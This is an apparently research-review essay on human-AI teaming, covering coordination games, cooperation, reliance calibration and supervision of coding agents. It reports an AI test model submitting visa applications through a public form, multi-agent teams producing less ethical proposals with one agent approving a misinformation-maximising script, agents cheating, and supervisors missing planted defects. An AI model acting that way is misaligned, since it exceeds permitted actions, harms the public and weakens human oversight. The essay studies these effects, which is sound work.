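These tools can harm people outside the team. Less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and thieves may steal IDs or use them to pick targets. IDs are also useless until other parties recognise them, whereas a team can benefit from approvals and rollbacks straight away, even if hardly anyone else uses them.

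An incident in 2026 shows how long an agent's actions can take to come to light. A model that Anthropic was testing submitted one US visa application in May and 19 in August through a public web form. Anthropic told the State Department in October, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Officials had processed none of the applications, so the delay apparently did little harm. But a victim who had to notice the problem without being told might have waited longer.

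The White House task force responded by telling AI companies that they must report and remedy such incidents. It called this a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalties for companies that don't comply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set stricter rules since 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe security incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. These deadlines therefore don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed.

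### Losses that nobody can cap, notice or trace

A ward may have a spending limit, an insurance policy and a certified agent. The spending limit almost removes the need to trust the machine. The ward now relies on whoever designed the payment system, but that system has a single job, and staff can test it by trying to place an order slightly above the limit. Checking whether the payment system can enforce a limit is much easier than checking the machine's values.

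Insurers and auditors have their own priorities. An auditor may want to keep a client, and an insurer may want to avoid paying a claim. Relying on them can still be an improvement, because courts can penalise them and they have reputations to lose. But the ward still has to trust someone whose motives it can't fully check.

All of these arrangements work badly for small harms spread over many people. Suppose the ordering agent gives slightly too much weight to price and buys cheaper dressings, which raise the infection rate from 2.0% to 2.2%. A ward with 500 patients a year would see 11 infections instead of 10. Nobody would notice, and no patient could show that theirs was the extra one. In a thousand such wards, the agent would cause a thousand extra infections a year while staying within its spending limit.

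The armour example is harder still. Suppose the machine advises against armour when the chance of a threat is 0.7, and the soldier goes in unprotected and is injured. No rollback can undo the injury. Everyone notices the injury, but it looks like bad luck because the machine's estimate was accurate. Investigators could trace the advice to the machine and find that it worked as designed, giving equal weight to health and time. The developer could defend that weighting as a reasonable choice, and an auditor might well agree.

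A commander could prevent the injury by ordering soldiers to take armour wherever the estimated threat was above a certain level. The machine would then only estimate the threat and would no longer decide how much time an injury is worth. But the commander would have to choose the level. For the soldier in the example, the right level is 0.43, which follows from a weight on health that no real soldier could state.

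## How well do people and machines coordinate when neither knows the other's aims?

Researchers have used games to test how well a person and a machine work together when neither can see the other's priorities. A game has a score, so an experimenter can measure how well a pair did without first deciding whose priorities were right. In some of these games both players receive the same score, so their aims are identical. In others, a player can gain at a partner's expense.

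### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Most of the kitchens are designed so that the cooks have to keep out of each other's way or divide up the work.

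Developers often train game-playing agents by having them play against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. Carroll and colleagues explain why it can fail when the players share a score. In a contest, an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent. In their example of a shared-score game, an agent goes left because a perfect partner would then make the choice that earns both 8 points. But the human partner chooses wrongly, and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

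Researchers recruited 60 people online, and each person played in five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained with copies of itself, and another with a varied population of agents. The third had trained with a crude imitation of a human player, built from recordings of people playing together in about 16 games per kitchen. This third agent scored higher with people than the other two agents did in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two kitchens. In some cases it did better with people than people did with each other.

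The other agents failed in ordinary ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually moved as if everyone went round in the same direction. People had no such rule, so the two cooks kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, an agent waited for soup from the top pot while its partner was filling the bottom one.

People partly made up for an agent's shortcomings by learning its habits and getting out of its way. Carroll and colleagues think this may be why the differences between agents were smaller with real people than with simulated ones. A team's score can therefore make a machine look like a better partner than it is, because the person is doing most of the adapting.

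### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they choose the same lever, which earns 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Agents that trained separately have probably settled on different levers, so they match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. They would do far better by choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but self-play never leads them to it.

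Other-play changes what an agent trains for. It pairs the agent with a partner whose labels for equivalent things have been shuffled, and looks for the policy with the highest value of

average over all shuffles φ of J(own policy, φ(partner's policy)),

where J is the score the two policies earn together. A shuffle can swap any of the nine 1-point levers, so a policy of always choosing one of them is worth 1/9. No shuffle can move the 0.9 lever, so choosing it is worth 0.9.

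Hu and colleagues then used the card game Hanabi, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other hints. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. The table gives average scores, out of a maximum of 25, for agents built on two existing training methods. One of these, which they call auxiliary, also trains the agent to predict which cards are playable.

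| Training method | With the partner it trained with | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Basic, with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Auxiliary self-play | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Auxiliary, with other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pair of basic self-play agents, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent giving it and "play your second card" to the agent receiving it.

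Twenty members of a board game club played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so coordinating well with other machines did not guarantee that it would coordinate well with people. Even with the other-play agent, 45% of games ended early because the pair made too many mistakes. The study was small, and the club members didn't play each other, so we can't say how far either agent fell short of a human partner.

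### Conventions and values

These pairs wanted exactly the same thing and still failed, because they had different conventions. A convention is a way of doing things that works as long as everyone does it, like driving on the left. One way to tell a convention from a value is to ask whether a partner would mind switching. A cook who goes round the kitchen clockwise would happily go the other way if everybody did, but a soldier who wants armour would mind going without it.

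*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners who all try to score well adds onions to the pot anyway, which makes a mixed soup that matches no order. The proposed remedy is to train the agent with partners who have different preferences, even preferences that lower the score.

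An onlooker can easily mistake a misunderstanding for a difference in aims, or the reverse. Carroll and colleagues call the colliding agents "headstrong", and a person stuck in a corridor with one might well conclude that it puts its own route first, even though it earns no reward for getting its way. Someone could also attribute what happened with the onions to a misunderstanding when the agent was trained to put the score first.

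Conventions are the easier problem because a machine can learn several and follow whichever its partner seems to be using, without either side giving anything up. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent with 25 people after training it on a range of conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents whose average score beat the 3.25 average with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

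### Language models and a light bulb

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that language models often failed to coordinate with each other in nine simple games, even though models trained on text about how people do things might be expected to choose the conventions that people would.

In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns both players 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a reward of at most 1 point. If they have agreed what the light means, they score 10 by using it. Without an agreement, Bob is as likely to be wrong as right, so using the light earns ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 on average. Removing the wall always earns 10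 − 5 = 5, so strangers should remove it.

Pairs of different models mostly scored well below 5. In one round, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either meaning of the light, but used it anyway, with "on" meaning cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" meaning dog the natural convention and guessed wrong.

Models coordinated worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. Before being told, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. Afterward, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

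More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe solution when several larger ones didn't. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

Giving the models a short set of written principles helped a good deal. With the instruction to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, they consistently removed the wall. Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Since the same principles worked across several games, this is some evidence that agreed rules can substitute for shared values. However, the principles also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played.

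Every player in these experiments was a machine. In another game that depends on the meanings of words, models scored about as well as people had in an earlier study and used the same strategies. This is encouraging for teams of people and machines, but it doesn't test how well they coordinate with each other.

### Partners who can exploit each other

Shared conventions are not enough when one partner can gain by letting the other down. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. In one standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5.

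*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in repeated games of this general kind. The best algorithm overall cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played with people, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

The researchers then let players send messages from a fixed list before each round, and extended the algorithm to use them. The new version, called S#, starts by working out a set of strategies for the game. It sets aside any strategy that can't earn at least its current target, or aspiration level, and prefers one that fits its partner's latest proposal. It follows that strategy for m rounds and then adjusts its target:

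new target = λᵐ × old target + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the target moves. Suppose that λᵐ is 0.8, that the target starts at 4, and that attempts to exploit the partner fail and earn only 1 point a round. The target falls to 3.4 and then to 2.92. Mutual cooperation pays 3, so it is now good enough.

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, with 66 participants, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and the algorithm S#. S# cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. But without messages, S# often failed to establish cooperation with people, as *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* also notes.

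Pairs of S# did better than pairs of people or pairs of one person and S#. People often broke off cooperation that was working and almost always lost points by doing so. Many also broke some of their promises, while S# usually did what it said it would.

This may be the best laboratory evidence that a team can work without shared values, because S# pursues its own payoff and gives no weight to fairness. The algorithm it is built on kept exploiting a weaker algorithm that gave in, and switched to fair strategies only when its partner resisted. The people in the study got a cooperative partner because the game was repeated and they could punish exploitation, as in the theory of repeated dealing. This protection is of little use to someone who can't tell when a machine is exploiting them.

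### Telling people that the partner is a machine

The participants in that study didn't know whether they were playing with a person or a machine, and many couldn't work it out, whereas members of a real mixed team usually know. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) studied how knowing this affects cooperation in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*.

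Bots were better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but telling participants that they were playing with a bot removed this advantage. The effect of telling them persisted even as they gained experience of the bot's cooperative behaviour. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, attributed this to "prejudice" in comments to Scientific American.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a good record will calibrate trust. Participants could see the machine's record, but they still cooperated less when they knew it was a machine than when they didn't, even though it behaved the same way. Hiding the machine's identity would restore cooperation, but it would deceive the people whose trust is at issue. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues want standards for how much efficiency society should give up for transparency.

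### Trusted and exploited

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but were less likely to cooperate in return when the partner was an AI. They felt guilty about exploiting a person but not about exploiting a machine.

In one game, the first player can either end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain a selfish choice.

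Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, reran this game and a prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared their choices with those of 604 earlier participants in the United States. In both countries, the AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
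|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player in the trust game | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Second player in the trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The tendency to exploit machines is evidently not universal. In Japan, there were no statistically significant signs of exploitation. Japanese participants who did exploit an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

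An AI playing first would score more on average by trusting than by stopping if the chance of a cooperative reply were above 30/70, or about 43%. At these rates, it would average 0.56 × 70 = 39 points by trusting the Japanese participants, but only 0.34 × 70 = 24 by trusting the Americans, less than the 30 it could get by stopping. An AI that learned from such results would stop trusting Americans, including the 34% who would have cooperated, and those players would then get 30 points instead of 70.

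The machine may also be acting for a person. Karpus and colleagues have in mind cases such as a cyclist who meets someone else's self-driving car. A cyclist who pushes in because the car will always brake delays its passengers, whether or not the car feels anything.

### Less generous, but about as trusting

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a 2025 review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, covers 162 studies that compared people's responses to human partners and to machines that performed equally well. It pools the results of 146 of them. The effect sizes below are the difference between the average response to machines and the average response to humans, in units of the typical spread between people. Negative figures mean people showed less of the behaviour with a machine.

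| Response | Effect of having a machine as partner |
|---|---|
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 |
| Trust, as stated | −0.11 |
| Trust, as shown in behaviour | −0.02 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 |
| Performance on the task | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects are clearly different from zero. An effect of 0.65 is fairly large. If the responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a human partner will be more generous than a randomly chosen person with a machine partner about 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

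The review fits the finding that people trust machines but feel fewer scruples about them. It fits the American results less well, since strategic choices hardly differed on average. But an average over different games and countries can hide a large effect in some of them, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test what might make this effect larger or smaller.

The result for task performance suggests that people in mixed teams do their part about as well with a machine as with an equally capable human. But the pooled studies were published between 2003 and 2024, so they all predate today's language models, and in some of them a person secretly operated the machine.

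### A team of well-behaved agents

In teams of people and machines, the machine is increasingly a group of agents. A person gives a job to one agent, which divides it among several others. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared such groups with a single agent running the same model in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a paper from Anthropic.

In all 12 tasks, business success conflicted with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy had to write a proposal, for example on how to raise a bank's profits. These ten drew on cases in which US regulators had taken action against real companies. In the other two, agents wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection where false stories drew more views. The other had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, when treating someone cost eight times as much as discharging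 them.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy, ethics meant following the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on its seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, but it was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

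The transcripts suggest how this happened. An agent asked only for financial projections produced them, and its instructions did not include the ethical limits. Some agents objected, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent wrote a script that promoted as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method itself but approved the script without comment.

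With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini didn't show the general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the teamwork instructions. So the effect isn't universal, and better training can reduce it.

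This finding still matters for anyone trying to check a machine's values, because the same model settled trade-offs differently when it worked in a team. Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, but here dividing up the work was enough to change the model's behavior. A soldier who had somehow verified how much weight the machine gave to health would have to verify it again if the machine began passing parts of the search to other agents.

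The person in charge of such a team may also miss some of the dissent, because the final proposal can look unanimous if the agents that objected have dropped out of the conversation.

### Who sets the score

People and machines can succeed together without anyone checking the machine's values, as some pairs did in the Overcooked kitchens and the repeated games. But the experimenters had set the payoffs in advance, so they could tell which pairs had succeeded. In Overcooked, they also gave both players the same payoff, so the players mainly had to follow compatible conventions.

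A pair can score well and still not give the person what they want. Suppose the Overcooked player who dislikes onions values a tomato soup at 3 and an onion soup at 1. With an agent that keeps using onions whatever the player does, the pair delivers ten onion soups. With an agent that follows the player's lead, the pair delivers only six tomato soups, because the tomatoes are further away. If every soup earns 20 points, the first pair scores 200 and the second 120, but their soups are worth 10 and 18 to the player.

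The same difficulty would arise if someone turned the search for threats into a game with a shared score. The designer would have to decide how many points to deduct for an injury and for a delay. That would set the same weight on health for both soldier and machine, removing the disagreement that the armour example is about.

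## Does matching reliance to a machine's reliability make the team better?

The soldier's best choice between armour and speed depends on how much an injury matters, but searching the building shows whether there was a threat. People ask machines many questions with checkable answers like this, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether a hotel review is fake. Researchers can count how often the machine is right, so people can in principle match their reliance to its reliability, though doing so helps the team less than one might expect.

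### Good and bad reliance

Someone who accepts everything from a machine that is right 80% of the time follows its bad advice as well as its good advice, so a high acceptance rate proves little. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people follow a machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. They found that researchers still don't agree on how to score this.

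*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts decisions into four outcomes: people follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice or override wrong advice. If a question has only two possible answers, people are correct only when they follow right advice or override wrong advice, so the team's accuracy is the combined share of those two outcomes.

Experimenters learn more if people answer once before they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) takes the cases where person and machine disagreed and one of them was right, and calculates two rates:

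switching rate s = times the person gave up a wrong answer for the machine's right one / times only the machine was right

holding rate h = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice / times only the person was right

A person who accepts everything has s = 1 and h = 0. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that some researchers add such figures together, some take their ratio and some keep them separate. Keeping them separate seems safer, because in a combined figure a rise in one can hide a fall in the other.

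Suppose a person working alone gets 70 cases out of 100 right and a machine gets 80. How much they can gain by working together depends on whether they make mistakes on the same cases. The figures are invented, and the second-to-last row assumes s = 0.8 and h = 0.6.

| Out of 100 cases | Mistakes never coincide | Mistakes are unrelated | Machine errs only where the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
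| Both right | 50 | 56 | 70 |
| Only the machine right | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Team that always picks the right side | 100 | 94 | 80 |
| Team with s = 0.8 and h = 0.6 | 86 | about 84 | 78 |
| Machine alone | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The team's lead over the machine is

h × (cases only the person gets right) − (1 − s) × (cases only the machine gets right).

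If the mistakes are unrelated, this comes to 0.6 × 14 − 0.2 × 24 = 3.6 cases. In the last column, the same person makes the team two cases worse.

No real team could always pick the right side, because nobody always knows which side is right. A team can therefore fall short of 94 even if nobody relied on the machine badly. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, which picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected score given the information available.

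The National Academies committee, citing Chiou and Lee, says that calibration doesn't matter when person and machine do well and badly on the same cases. In the last column, for example, someone who knew exactly when to defer would only equal the machine. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that fits this. Showing people the AI's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but did not significantly affect the accuracy of their joint decisions.

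But the committee also notes that people may sensibly rely on a machine that is less accurate than they are if this frees them for something more important.

### Teams against their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

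The average effect depended on which member was stronger. When the person was stronger, the team outperformed both members, by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. Teams also did worse than their stronger member when they chose between fixed options (−0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero).

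The formula above explains part of this. If the machine in the example were right 95% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, only the machine would be right in 28.5 cases and only the person in 3.5. With the same s and h, the team would then get 3.6 fewer cases right than the machine working alone.

People may also judge advice better on tasks they are good at. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments that both used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. If mistakes were unrelated, someone with the s and h in the table would have scored about 75% on the reviews and 83% on the birds. People actually did worse than this on the reviews and better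 on the birds, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who know a task well also know better when to trust themselves.

The same researchers have since automated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those the team did worse than its better member working alone, by 0.35.

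So language models have not removed the shortfall. It may have grown, but the uncertainty ranges for 2024 and 2026 overlap. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only an association. The researchers checked the AI agents on just 30 papers at each stage.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore weaker evidence about other ways of sharing work. A team that does worse than the machine alone may still be necessary where the law or safety requires a person.

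### Counting the same evidence twice

Overlapping evidence can make decisions worse when people don't notice the overlap. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds and sees a shadow on an X-ray that favours a fracture by 3 to 1. She has also watched the patient move easily, which counts 5 to 1 against. The combined odds are 3 to 5, so she should decide against a fracture. A machine given only the same X-ray then reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies by 3 again, gets 9 to 5 and changes her mind.

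The machine read the shadow correctly, and the doctor gave its evidence the weight it would have deserved if it had been new. But she had already taken the shadow into account, so she counted it twice. She would have done better to trust the machine less than its reliability warranted. If she had given its evidence a quarter of that weight, it would have multiplied the odds of a fracture by only about 1.3, and she would still have concluded that there was no fracture.

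Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this happens to someone who ignores overlap completely. Let λ be the share of the machine's clues that the person already has, and β the weight the person gives the machine, where 1 is full weight. If λ is greater than 1 − β/2, a weak machine makes the person less accurate than they would be alone. Here "weak" means that the machine's clues carry less than

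(β + 2λ − 2) / β

times as much information as the person's. With an overlap of 90%, a person who gives the machine full weight is better off without it unless its clues carry at least 80% as much information as their own. At half weight, the figure falls to 60%. The price of low trust is that it wastes the advice of a strong machine.

MIT's announcement of the work, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), warns that performance suffers more if the AI is more capable. In the model, this holds only over a limited range. With an overlap of 90% and full weight, accuracy falls as the machine gains information, until it has about 29% as much as the person, and then recovers. The loss is also small. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would drop to about 79% at the worst point.

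Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o they reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, they scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better.

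The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed it 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read the AI's reasoning while the rule used only two numbers.

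This is good evidence that people can lose accuracy by trusting a strong machine too little. It hardly tests the warning about double counting, because the estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and at the workers' level of trust the model predicts harm only when overlap exceeds about 86%.

### What to show the person

Knowing that a machine is right 80% of the time doesn't help someone decide whether it is right this time. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested more specific information with 272 people, who judged from personal details whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI's prediction, either by itself or with one of three additions: the AI's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that prediction, or both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people.

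To produce the last of these, the researchers trained a decision tree, a branching set of rules, on the AI's past successes and mistakes. Each branch ended in a group of similar individuals, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about that group.

The researchers have given two accounts of the outcome. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), written for doctors, reports that stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 paper, however, reports that any information about the AI's performance improved results compared with none, and that accuracy on similar cases improved calibration only slightly more than confidence scores did.

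Either way, information about the case at hand helped people tell good advice from bad. How much it would help in practice is harder to predict, because the researchers chose which mistakes people saw. The AI made eight mistakes in 40 scored cases. Four came with a low figure that served as a warning, and four with a misleadingly high one. A real system might give warnings for more or fewer of its mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes the same point about confidence scores, which help people more when they are reliably higher for the AI's right answers than for its wrong ones.

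Explanations are the other common remedy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared them with probabilities for each possible answer. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles, and in another, 80 students answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. A participant's accuracy is therefore 0.6 times the share of the AI's right answers they followed plus 0.4 times the share of its wrong ones they corrected.

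| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

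Students scored 24.6% on the puzzles without AI, and seeing the AI's answer helped a great deal. Showing other information alongside the answer made no statistically clear difference, and even the best group only about matched the AI's own score of 60%. A rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the others, and otherwise kept the student's, would have scored 69.5%, but the researchers calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers.

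On the logic questions, students did clearly best when they saw the AI's explanations, and they scored well above the AI alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal argument better than a visual pattern. The AI's probabilities were also less informative on these questions, because it often gave wrong answers a probability near 100%. No group answered the logic questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether students with the AI also did better than students alone. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which may be a copying error, but separate comparisons support the accuracy result.

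Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations changed neither people's confidence nor how much they felt they relied on the AI.

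### Handing over the whole task

Half an hour of an agent's work gives people far more to check than a single answer does. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use a coding agent on a task from a real hiring test. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave.

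The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute measure, which was easy to get wrong. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. If "likely to leave" is defined as "works few hours", a model given people's hours will predict it almost perfectly without providing any information about who leaves.

Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 fell into the trap and none of them noticed. Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but understood less of what they had made. One designer delivered everything the task asked for but could not answer any of the questions about it. How much control participants kept had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and +0.73 with understanding.

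The paper offers only thin evidence for another claim in its summary, that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants who understood their work well scored 62% on validity and the others scored 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small a group. Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses to test.

Participants who had been more comfortable trusting and delegating to AI beforehand were much more confident in their results, but their results were no better. Expertise helped only if people used it, and three of the eight experts showed no understanding of their own solution.

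In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose programs sometimes contained a defect that the researchers had planted and the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Beginners in Python, the language of the tasks, fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So supervising a machine well may require skill at the task, not just experience with the machine.

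People may pay closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect half the time when it came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one time out of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who supervises a machine that rarely fails.

### How supervising can wear down skill

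Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervisors tend to lose their knowledge of the work once a machine does it for them. This is a problem if they need that knowledge to supervise. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails.

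Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents. Supervisors who mostly approve get little practice at looking for evidence or working through problems, so their skill and attention decline and they begin to judge work by cues such as fluent writing or passed tests. Their approvals may then be used to train the agent. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more of them, which makes careful checking even harder.

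The evidence is uneven. Research on older automation supports the claim that operators lose skill and awareness. For generative AI, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of critical thinking, developers' accounts of tedious reviewing, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They suggest the training loop is possible but don't demonstrate it. The studies by Ma and Dissanayake each lasted a single session, so they show weak supervision but can't show whether it worsens over time.

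Even a moderate decline in the person's performance could make the team less accurate than the machine alone. In the earlier example with unrelated mistakes, if the person's own accuracy falls from 70% to 60% and their holding rate from 0.6 to 0.4, the team gets about 78 cases right instead of 84. A manager might then remove the person, and lose whatever protection they gave against rare mistakes that do far more harm than the average one.

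Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect users to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works. They accept that better explanations and records would help, but point out that people need skill and attention to use them. They also argue that we can't count on better-aligned machines to make supervision unnecessary, because such machines don't exist yet and training on users' approval can't produce them if the users have stopped checking.

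In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but people evidently can get better at fixing such defects within a session.

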